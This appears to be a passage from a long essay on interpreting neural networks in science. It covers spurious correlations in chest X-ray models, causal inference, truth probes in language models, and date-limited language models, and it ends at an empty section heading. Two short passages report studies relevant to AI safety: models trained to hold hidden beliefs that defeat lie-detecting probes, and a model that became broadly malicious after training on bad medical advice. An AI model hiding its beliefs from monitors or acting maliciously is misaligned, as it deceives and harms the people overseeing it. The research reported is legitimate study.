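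Eklund's finding is the hardest for Hacking's argument to explain. Different programmers wrote the three packages, but all three relied on nearly the same assumption about noise, so their agreement was weak evidence that a result was real. The encyclopedia entry notes that methods can be independent in their physical processes or in their theoretical assumptions, and the packages lacked the second kind of independence. The software's users also needed theory, which Hacking says microscope users can ignore. Someone who knows no optics can see a platelet's dots, but a significant cluster exists only relative to a theory of what noise looks like.

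### How far the comparison with networks goes

Many of these mistakes have close counterparts in work on neural networks. Searching 10,000 SAE features for the one that best matches a diagnosis is much like the alignment program's search of 10,000 placements for the best match with Einstein. Eklund used scans of people at rest as a null model, as researchers can use random networks to test reading methods. The three software packages agreed because they shared assumptions, and two SAEs of different designs may agree because both assume that activations are sums of a few directions.

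The comparison first fails at recording, where networks have the advantage. A computer reads out activations exactly, apart from rounding, and reading them does not damage them as osmium damages a membrane. The same radiograph can go through the same network a thousand times with the same result. Researchers can also set any activation to any value, so Hacking's first ground for trust is available far more often than it is for cells. The closest equivalent to osmium damage is an intervention that pushes activations into a combination that no real input produces, as in the misleading patching experiment described earlier. Even with exact recording, results still depend on chance, through which patients happen to be in the data and which random weights training started from.

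Hacking's second ground is weaker for networks because probes, SAEs and gradients all start from the same weights and activations, and no equivalent of the fluorescence microscope examines the network by another physical route. This limitation matters less because the doubt is about how people interpret the weights and activations, not about their values. The useful independent check on an interpretation is a method that does not share the first method's assumptions, as the permutation test in Eklund's study did not assume a bell-shaped curve. A second network trained on other data is a different specimen, so agreement between the two networks raises separate questions.

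The more serious difference is that in microscope AI the network is an instrument as well as a specimen. Hacking counts a digitised picture as seeing with a microscope because an unbroken series of physical events connects the object to the image, but he does not count a drawing made from memory. By that standard, the activity of the shadow feature for one patient could count as an observation of that patient, since X-rays passed through her chest and their traces passed through the network. The general claim that the shadow precedes heart failure is different, because it rests on how the hospital collected its images and records. That happened before training, just as osmium had acted before the electron beam reached the slice. Imaging every patient on one machine, as suggested earlier, would be like Dubochet's group preparing the bacteria without osmium.

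## Spurious correlations, associations and causes

Imaging every patient on one machine would keep the radiograph network from learning what images from a portable machine look like, but the shadow might still predict heart failure without causing it. Suppose smoking scars the base of the lung and also damages the heart. The scar would then precede heart failure in every hospital, but removing it would not protect the heart.

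An associational claim about the shadow is that people who have it develop heart failure more or less often than people who don't. If *X* is 1 for people with the shadow and *Y* is 1 for people who develop heart failure, this means

P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = 1) ≠ P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = 0).

A causal claim is that changing the shadow would change how many people develop heart failure:

P(*Y* = 1 | do(*X* = 1)) ≠ P(*Y* = 1 | do(*X* = 0)).

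Here "do" means changing the patients themselves, whereas in the formula for Shapley values it meant changing the numbers that enter a model. A spurious claim is false even as a claim about association, because the regularity does not hold in the phenomenon. In the smoking example the association is real and stable, so a doctor can use the shadow to decide whom to monitor. But a company looking for a treatment needs the causal claim, which is false.

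### Two hospitals and a printed mark

Observational data, which record what happened without any experiment, cannot settle causal claims by themselves. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans to train a network that detects pneumonia. At the first hospital 30% of the patients have pneumonia, and at the second 3%. Only the first prints a mark in the corner of its scans. The scans then divide as follows:

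| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | 15% | 35% |
| No mark | 1.5% | 48.5% |

These four numbers are the joint distribution of the mark and pneumonia, the probability of every combination of the two. However long a network trains on such scans, they can teach it nothing about the mark and pneumonia beyond these numbers. But there are two ways to write the joint distribution of a mark *m* and a disease *d*:

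P(*m*, *d*) = P(*m*) × P(*d* | *m*) = P(*d*) × P(*m* | *d*).

The first version matches a causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects) in which the mark causes pneumonia. The second matches a graph in which pneumonia causes the mark, perhaps because radiographers mark the scans of sick patients more often. Both graphs fit the table exactly, and so does a third in which the choice of hospital affects both the mark and pneumonia.

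The two graphs give different predictions for interventions. To predict what happens when somebody sets a variable, we delete the factor for that variable and keep the rest. If nobody prints marks, the first graph gives P(*d* | no mark), which is 3%, and the second gives P(*d*), which is 16.5%.

| Causal graph | Patients with pneumonia if nobody prints marks | Scans with a mark if doctors cure everyone |
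|---|---|---|
| The mark causes pneumonia | 3% | 50% |
| Pneumonia causes the mark | 16.5% | 41.9% |
| The hospital affects both | 16.5% | 50% |

More scans would make the four numbers in the joint distribution more precise without favouring any of the graphs. Recording the hospital would not show whether the mark or the hospital makes the difference, because the two never vary separately. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem, according to which knowing every observational probability is almost never enough to answer all questions about interventions. Extra assumptions from outside the data can help. Common sense, for example, rules out the first graph.

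Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the network uses only the mark. A researcher finds a feature for the mark, and when she erases the mark from a scan, the predicted risk falls from 30% to 3%. Her intervention on the model is sound, and she describes the network correctly. But a ban on printing marks would leave the share of patients with pneumonia at 16.5%.

Haufe and colleagues warn against mistaking associations for causes when using explanations of a model to choose what to change. If a genetic condition affects behaviour, a model may detect the condition from the behaviour. Treating the behaviour would then change the model's output but not the condition.

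As with the DNA extraction kits, whether the association is spurious depends on the claim. It is real for patients at these two hospitals as long as neither changes its practice, but spurious for pneumonia in general, since a third hospital might mark every scan or none. A network that used only the mark would have an AUROC of about 0.75 on new scans pooled from both hospitals, but exactly 0.5 on scans from either one alone.

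### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). The radiology reports indicated pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans. Ranking scans by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A network trained on both collections reached 0.931 on new scans from the two combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans and 0.733 on the NIH scans taken separately.

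To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, they built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but they varied how many of the cases came from each hospital. They tested each model on new patients from the same two hospitals and from a third source, Indiana University's network.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC, Indiana |
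|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospitals differed more, the networks appeared to improve but did worse in Indiana. The apparent improvement is strong evidence that the networks used which hospital a scan came from, because the researchers changed little else. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

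Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise NIH scans and found that about 36 of 49 regions in an average image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image, and its style differs between hospitals, but erasing it would not have solved the problem. A network also distinguished scans taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model built for just one hospital can learn a shortcut too.

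Early COVID-19 detectors had a more extreme version of this problem. Their developers often took all the positive scans from one source and all the negatives from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated this design with 408 positive scans, collected mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative scans from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on scans from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish scans, whose positives and negatives came from more similar sources, lost a similar amount when tested on the first dataset.

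They also swapped the left and right markers between a positive and a negative scan. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative scan and divided them by nearly 300 for the positive scan. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative scan's odds by more than the marker had, and none lowered the positive scan's odds as much. These effects come from a single pair of scans, so their size may not be typical.

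A test at another hospital can miss such shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays through the body at new hospitals too. If men are more often infected everywhere, a network can gain accuracy everywhere by recognising men. Zech and colleagues mention a similar problem with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network may learn to detect the tube, which is a reliable sign at any hospital that treats the condition. It would then miss patients in an emergency department who need a tube but do not have one yet.

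Researchers have since begun to screen datasets for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that test for particular shortcuts. Differences in sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative scans in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes these tests may still contain other shortcuts. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), adding more data does not reliably fix the problem, and the pipeline's developers recommend checking the data before training a model.

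### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model learned simple, readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the project chose logistic regression for use with patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the asthma problem alone would have been easy to fix, but the researchers worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

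The rule described the data correctly, since pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients. Doctors explained that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which was effective enough to lower their death rate. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, another account of the project, describes the doctors as thinking that the pattern was "probably" true and that prompt admission probably explained it.

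The hospital mark has no effect on pneumonia, but asthma may well have affected survival in these data, through the care it triggered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without intensive care pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and 20% of patients with it, and that intensive care prevents three quarters of deaths. If only patients with asthma receive it, 5% of them die, half the rate of the others. The statement "asthma halves the death rate" is then true, even as a causal claim, as long as hospitals keep their admission policy. If a hospital relied on the model and sent patients with asthma home, 20% of them would die. Anyone making a causal claim therefore needs to specify which other conditions stay the same.

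Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again in 14,199 patients, using a model that adds up a separate, visible curve for each input variable and for a few pairs of variables. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Experts could delete or redraw the asthma term. The model also made chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain look protective, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive care explained these patterns too. Experts could use the curves to find questionable terms, but they needed medical knowledge to decide which ones were wrong.

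### Enzymes that prefer certain DNA

Laboratory instruments can introduce spurious correlations, just as hospitals can. Transcription factors, proteins that help control which genes are active, mostly bind to regions of DNA that are not tightly packed. To find these regions, biologists add an enzyme that cuts exposed DNA and count the cuts at each position. ATAC-seq uses the enzyme Tn5 for this, and DNase-seq uses DNase-I. Both enzymes cut more readily at some DNA sequences than at others.

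*ChromBPNet* (Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to predict the cuts from the DNA sequence and used attribution to find which letters mattered. For the total number of cuts in a region, the important sequences matched known transcription factors. For the exact position of the cuts in ATAC-seq data, many important sequences matched no known factor and looked like preferences of the Tn5 enzyme. These sequences do affect where the cuts fall, since changing the letters would make Tn5 cut elsewhere. They mislead only when someone presents them as facts about how cells control their genes. A correlation can therefore be causal in the experiment that produced the data and still be spurious as a claim about the phenomenon being studied.

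Pampari and colleagues separated the two influences by training two networks. They trained a small one on stretches of DNA with few cuts, where transcription factors should be absent, so that it learned mainly the enzyme's preferences. They then froze it, trained a larger network on what the small one left unexplained, and kept only the larger network's predictions.

The Tn5 sequences disappeared from the attributions, and the corrected networks for the two enzymes agreed much better. On a scale where 0 means identical profiles, the measured ATAC-seq and DNase-seq profiles differed by 0.81, the uncorrected predictions by 0.58 and the corrected ones by 0.26. A negative control also supports the correction. GM12878 cells do not produce GATA transcription factors, so a GATA binding sequence should leave no trace of a bound protein there. Only the uncorrected predictions showed such a trace.

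The method worked because the researchers knew the enzyme's preferences and had data in which those preferences acted almost alone. If the small network had also learned some transcription factors, the correction would have removed real biology. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) checked for this before training 1,015 models covering 203 cell types. In the Alzheimer's case, by contrast, nobody has a model of how blood handling alone changes the length of DNA fragments.

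Newer models may need a similar check. Cakmakci and Li (2026), in *DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models*, trained networks to guess hidden DNA letters from a profile of cuts or protein binding. The networks guessed more accurately from profiles predicted by models such as AlphaGenome than from measured profiles. The corrected ChromBPNet predictions were closer to the measurements. Some of this gap is expected, because a model computes its profile from the DNA without experimental noise, and the gap does not prove that the models learned anything spurious. But researchers who analyse predicted profiles may find a closer link to the DNA sequence than the experiments support.

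### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, prove that an agent that keeps making good decisions across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, however it was trained. Researchers could therefore, in principle, recover causes from a network that is robust enough.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is how far its average score falls below the best possible. The environment changes through local interventions, which alter one variable regardless of the others' values, such as erasing every mark, and through random mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows which change occurred but cannot retrain. If its decisions are optimal after every such change, they determine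 the complete causal graph of the variables that affect the score, including all its probabilities. If its regret never exceeds a small amount δ, they determine the graph approximately. The errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.

The proof searches for the mixtures at which the best decision flips, and the two hospitals can show the idea. Suppose an agent must decide, without seeing the scan, whether to flag a patient. It gains a point for flagging someone with pneumonia and loses one for flagging someone without it, so it should flag whenever the chance of pneumonia exceeds one half. If the normal rate is *p* and an all-powerful experimenter gives pneumonia to a random share *q* of patients, the chance is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. It reaches one half when

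*q* = (½ − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

When *p* = 16.5%, the decision flips at *q* = 0.40. The experimenter then also erases all marks. If marks do nothing, the decision still flips at 0.40, but if they cause pneumonia, *p* falls to 3% and the decision flips at 0.48. An agent that always changes its decision at the right point must therefore have information about whether marks cause pneumonia.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment on which its score depends. This holds for classifying scans but not for treating a patient over several weeks, although Richens and Everitt expect to be able to relax the assumption. The theorem also requires that the best decision depend on the environment, and it does not cover a few finely tuned environments. The most demanding condition is that the agent must cope with interventions on all the variables in the environment,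 including hidden ones. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer interventions to have some causal knowledge, but they do not prove it.

Models trained only to predict rarely come close to meeting this condition. The pneumonia networks got worse when the scans came from a different hospital, so the theorem does not apply to them. It is more useful for showing what such models cannot do. To classify scans correctly after any change to the images or the disease rate, a network must know whether the disease causes the appearance of the images or the other way round. Training data that fix only the joint distribution normally do not settle this, and in that case no training method can guarantee robustness without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt accept this limit.

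Even if a network met the condition, the theorem would guarantee only that someone could work out a causal model from its decisions after many interventions. It would not guarantee that the network has a feature for each cause, or that an SAE would find one. To confirm that the network met the condition, researchers would have to change the environment in many ways or trust a simulator, and researchers who can do that can usually measure the causal effects directly. The theorem therefore offers little support for reading causes out of a network that has only been a good predictor.

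### When interventional training data help

Data from interventions can distinguish between causal graphs that otherwise fit the observations equally well. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a network receives labelled training data and unlabelled images from a changed environment. A change in the disease rate will change the images if the disease causes their appearance, but not if the images cause the disease. This comparison works only if we know that the disease rate is what changed.

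Random assignment shows why such information matters. Suppose both hospitals choose half of their scans at random and toss a coin to decide whether to mark each one. In the pooled data, 23.3% of patients with marked scans and 9.8% of those with unmarked scans have pneumonia, so the apparent risk is still more than twice as high with a mark. Among the randomised scans alone, the rate is 16.5% with or without a mark. A network that does not know which scans were randomised would still use the mark, though less than before.

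Even if the hospitals randomised all the marks, the network could still identify the hospital from the rest of the image, as the NIH scans show. An intervention on one variable therefore removes doubt about that variable but may leave doubt about others. It must also change that variable without changing other causes of the outcome. A hospital that switched from portable to fixed machines in the same month it opened a new ward would learn little about the effect of either change. For some variables, nobody can collect data from interventions. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to alter or randomise patients' care just to obtain unbiased training data, so hospitals cannot send pneumonia patients with asthma home at random to find out how many would die.

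## Whether language models encode the world or what people say about it

The pneumonia models learned misleading patterns from hospital records, but those records did include what happened to patients. A language model is one step further from the events themselves, because it learns by predicting the next word in large collections of text that people chose to write.

A feature in such a model that seems to track a fact may track the fact itself, what writers assert about it, or what some group of people believes about it. Suppose a feature is active for true statements and inactive for false ones. For "Tokyo is in Japan", all three possibilities give the same answer, as they do wherever writers are right. Testing thousands of such statements would therefore not separate them. Researchers need statements on which the possibilities diverge:

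| Statement | True | Most texts on the subject agree | Specialists believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans have only five senses | No | Yes | No |
| An aether carries light waves (in texts from before 1900) | No | Yes | Yes |

Physiologists count balance and the sense of where one's limbs are as senses, in addition to the familiar five. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Of these two examples, only the aether separates truth from the opinion of specialists, because the physicists were wrong.

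### Othello boards

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it. The model received only the moves and learned to continue games with legal ones. Nonlinear probes trained on its activations read the board accurately, but linear probes did poorly. When the researchers changed the activations to match a different board, the predicted moves changed too.

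The linear probes did poorly because they were trained to predict the wrong quantity. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *p* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The model encodes *m* = *c* × *p*, so the colour is *c* = *m* × *p*. A linear probe can add *m* and *p* but cannot multiply them. Once the researchers trained linear probes to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty", the probes could read the board. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), this works even for a single-layer version of the model.

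Othello-GPT is good evidence that learning to predict a sequence can lead a network to represent the situation the sequence describes. It cannot show whether a model represents the world or what people write about the world, because a correct list of moves fully determines the board and contains no opinions about it.

A modified experiment could test whether a model represents the games or the written record of them. Suppose the people who recorded the games usually wrote down the neighbouring square for one common move. A model that represented the record would put the disc on the wrong square. But some later moves would be illegal on the recorded board, so a model could predict them better by representing where the disc really was.

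### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for real geography and history in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They fed names to Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (weights and constants) and saved the activations at the last token of each name. A linear probe then predicted the latitude and longitude of a place, or the date of something such as a book or film. If *A* holds the activations and *Y* the true coordinates or dates, the probe's weights *W* make

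‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

as small as possible. The second part keeps the weights small so that the probe does not fit accidents of its training data. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returned to two of their data sets with a different probe, using 17,381 American places and 29,503 songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020. Half of each set was held out for testing.

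Training can add geographical information that was not in the place names, as the comparison with random networks showed for Pythia-160m. But writers seldom give the wrong location for Chicago, so a map of the world and a map of what people write about it look almost the same.

Reno would be a better test. Many people guess that it lies east of San Diego, because Nevada lies east of California, but it is about 2.6 degrees (some 240 kilometres) further west. If a probe that had not seen Reno in training put it west of San Diego, with a typical error well below that distance, the model's arrangement would match the map rather than the popular belief. Even so, the model might have learned the position from the minority of texts that give coordinates.

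### Truth directions

Some researchers have tried to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tests two of these methods on LLaMA 30b. The first, by Azaria and Mitchell, trains a probe on statements labelled true or false. After training on other topics, such as cities and animals, the probes classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37–41% of the time, worse than guessing. They may have detected that "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 53–60%.

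The second method, by Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It takes a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻ and trains a probe *p* to make

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

small. The first part asks the two numbers to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering one half every time. Levinstein and Herrmann got an accuracy of 50–57%, mostly because the probes had learned to recognise negation. A probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it satisfies the formula perfectly. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that logical consistency cannot single out truth anyway. Where there is a prevailing opinion, "most people believe this" also holds for exactly one of a statement and its negation.

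Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had more success with simpler statements, such as where a city is, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger. Their preferred probe uses the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋.

In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed from the direction for their negations in a middle layer, but the two matched in later layers. Training on statements together with their opposites helped probes work on new topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish translations. This suggests that the earlier failures came partly from the probes' training data, although adding negations had helped Levinstein and Herrmann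 only a little.

Marks and Tegmark also ruled out one form of the idea that the probes track what people write. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, though it makes the sentence false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model gives it was 0.85 for statements about where cities are and −0.63 for their negations. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on data sets with such negative correlations. The truth probes must therefore use something other than a sentence's probability, but they could still be tracking what writers would agree with.

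To find out whether the model uses the direction, they added it to the activations for false Spanish translations and subtracted it for true ones. If *D* is the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over statements, the effect on false statements is

(*D* after the change − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements).

An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it labels true ones. The results for the 13-billion-parameter model include:

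| Training data for the direction | Method | Effect, false to true | Effect, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Number comparisons, larger and smaller | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The last row is evidence that a large effect does not prove a direction stands for truth. The direction in that row came from text with no true or false labels, and probes trained on that text detected truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suspect that it had a large effect because truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) for the Spanish translations.

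Marks and Tegmark acknowledge in *The Geometry of Truth* that their statements cannot separate truth from what is "commonly believed". In one of their test sets, human raters supplied the labels, and only statements on which the raters agreed were kept. One statement labelled true is "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", although cooks treat tomatoes as vegetables. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers can label only statements they are sure about, so they leave out the disputed ones that would distinguish truth from consensus. A probe can also learn to match its labels without detecting what the model believes. Similarly, if an uncle's stock tips are always wrong, someone can predict prices well by reversing them, but the uncle doesn't believe those predictions.

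*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a truth direction could arise. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so detecting whether one statement is true helps a model predict the next. Suppose half of all texts come from careful writers, who are right 95% of the time, and the rest from careless writers, who are right 50% of the time. The next statement is then true about 80% of the time after a true statement and about 54% of the time after a false one. The paper's one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false statements along a direction.

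The same mechanism would also favor a feature that tracks consensus. If all the careful writers of a period believe in the aether, mentioning it is a sign of a careful text, and a model predicts text better by grouping claims about the aether with true claims.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that not every language model has a consistent truth direction, but finds that simple probes suffice where a model represents truth distinctly. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney tested four lie detectors, two of them probes. When prompts told models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But the probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which Cooney had verified in the models' written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

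### What other people believed

Features that represent other people's beliefs are also useful to a language model, since it has to predict what those people write. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that the aether carries light, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

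The model played the part convincingly with little change in its truth score, which is 0 for the average false statement and 1 for the average true one. In Llama 3.3 70B, further training on 300 answers in character raised the score of the period's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended those beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for statements accepted then and true now.

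Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the falsehoods a character would have accepted from those it would have rejected. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003 (a cosine of 1 would mean the same direction). This suggests that the model represents truth and the beliefs of a past group separately, although two random directions among thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, and truth would not help a probe that compares only false statements. The main limitation is that the truth probe was trained on statements that today's writers agree about, so the study separates past belief from modern consensus without showing whether the probe tracks truth or only that consensus.

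Another of their experiments shows that training can move the truth score without any change in the facts. A model trained further on bad medical advice became malicious in other ways too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Its truth scores for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible moved 28% of the way from false to true.

### Form, meaning and the aether

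Whether a language model could represent the world at all is a matter of dispute. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that it cannot learn meaning from text alone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The training data contain only form, the sequences of words.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which the speaker intends to communicate.
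3. Nobody can learn a relation from examples of only one side of it.
4. Therefore a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and other colleagues later called such a model "a stochastic parrot", meaning that it strings words together by their statistics. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. A fuller version of the reply would be:

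1. Training rewards accurate prediction of text.
2. What people write depends partly on how the world is, so text carries traces of the world.
3. Representing the world can therefore improve the prediction of text.
4. Therefore training may produce a model that represents the world.

The aether puts both arguments to the test. Imagine a model trained on everything written before 1900, in which 95% of the passages on the subject assert that an aether carries light. If the model gives that assertion a probability *q*, its average loss on these passages is

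−0.95 log *q* − 0.05 log(1 − *q*),

which is lowest at *q* = 0.95, whether or not the aether exists. With natural logarithms the loss there is 0.20. A model that gave the assertion a probability of only 0.05, because it is false, would have a loss of 2.85. On these passages, training rewards predicting what writers assert.

The texts also contain measurements. In 1887 Michelson and Morley compared the speed of light in different directions to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, and found no effect of the size they expected. Their readings depended on how light behaves, not on what they believed about it, so the third premise of Bender and Koller's argument is too strong. Othello-GPT is another counterexample, since it learned to represent a board that was never in its data.

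The reply, however, shows only that training can reward a model for representing the world. There were few such readings among billions of words, and physicists found ways to explain them while keeping the aether. A model could predict the readings equally well with or without the aether, just as the networks described earlier predicted orbits without learning Newtonian mechanics. Where most texts are wrong, a model will therefore probably learn, in most cases, to represent what writers say. It will correct their error only if evidence incompatible with it appears often enough in the text.

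### Models trained on old text

Researchers can test this by training a model only on text written before a certain date. Such a model should carry the errors of its period, and if it does not, it holds more than consensus. The categories that Sturgeon and colleagues used suggest a design. Researchers would train a truth probe on statements about which the period was right, then apply it to statements about which the period was wrong:

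| Example for a model that stops at 1900 | Use | If the feature tracks truth | If it tracks consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Training | True | True |
| Paris is in Spain | Training | False | False |
| An aether carries light | Test | False | True |
| The continents move | Test | True | False |

Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a cutoff date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. The Ranke-4B models have cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946, and Talkie-1930 is a larger model with 13 billion parameters. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish from before 1918. In finance, ChronoGPT has a version for each year from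 1999 to 2024, so researchers can test forecasts with a model that hasn't already learned the outcome.

Most published tests check whether the models keep to their dates. Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia and measured how surprising a description of each was to a model, in bits per byte. If a 100-byte description has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰⁰, for instance, the surprise is 200 bits, or 2 bits per byte. For models trained on old text, surprise began to rise around the end date, while for a modern Llama model it stayed flat. They also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year:

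| Model | End date | Correct, events before the end date | Correct, events after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, trained to follow instructions | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, trained on self-generated instructions | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900, trained to follow instructions | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |

These models mostly lack knowledge of later events, but they are also weak. If TypewriterLM failed to recognize an error of its period, this might mean only that it had learned too little. Even a few leaks of later text matter, because a single modern textbook could teach a model that there is no aether. TypewriterLM produced answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these to journals and other serials that began before 1913, whose later volumes had passed the date filter. Talkie-1930 correctly named the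 American president of 1936.

Instruction training can also introduce modern views if a modern model writes or judges the answers. Luo and colleagues limited TypewriterLM's training answers to words from old source passages and common function words. The model before any instruction training is safer for testing period errors.

The reported results for TypewriterLM don't test whether it shares the scientific errors of 1913. Luo and colleagues say that it reflects "one possible 1913 worldview" and that leaked modern social values would be hard to detect. *Lüshi-1840* mentions an earlier model of classical Chinese, with 318 million parameters, whose developers studied whether it separates real events from invented ones. That is closer to a test of truth, but they did not date their texts, and invented events are usually neither true nor believed by any writer. It is therefore still an open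 question whether a date-limited model can correct the errors of its period.

### What can be extracted

Researchers can realistically read consensus out of a language model, which is useful when nobody has time to read the literature. The truth probes already do this for simple statements. Researchers could also ask which group's consensus a feature follows, as Sturgeon and colleagues did for past characters.

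Extracting more than consensus from a language model is harder to justify, because it learns from text, whereas a network that predicts protein shapes learns from experimental results. Sharkey and colleagues mention a model one hundredth the size of GPT-3 that predicts the next token better than people do. This shows that the model knows more than people about text, but not necessarily about the subjects the text describes.

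A probe trained only on uncontroversial statements would show that a language model encodes more than consensus if it correctly classified statements that most of the model's training texts got wrong. On 20 such statements chosen in advance, a probe that tracked consensus would get nearly all wrong, and one that classified statements at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

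Even 15 correct answers would leave two possible explanations. The model may have given more weight to a few reliable writers who disagreed with the majority, or it may have inferred the answer from its recorded consequences. To separate these, researchers could remove every text that states the correct answer, retrain the model and repeat the test. If the probe still succeeded, the model would have learned something that none of the texts stated. If it failed, the model had at best identified which writers to trust, which would still help a scientist faced with a disputed literature. Models trained on photographs offer another check, since photographs don't record the photographer's opinions.

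## False discoveries when thousands of features are screened

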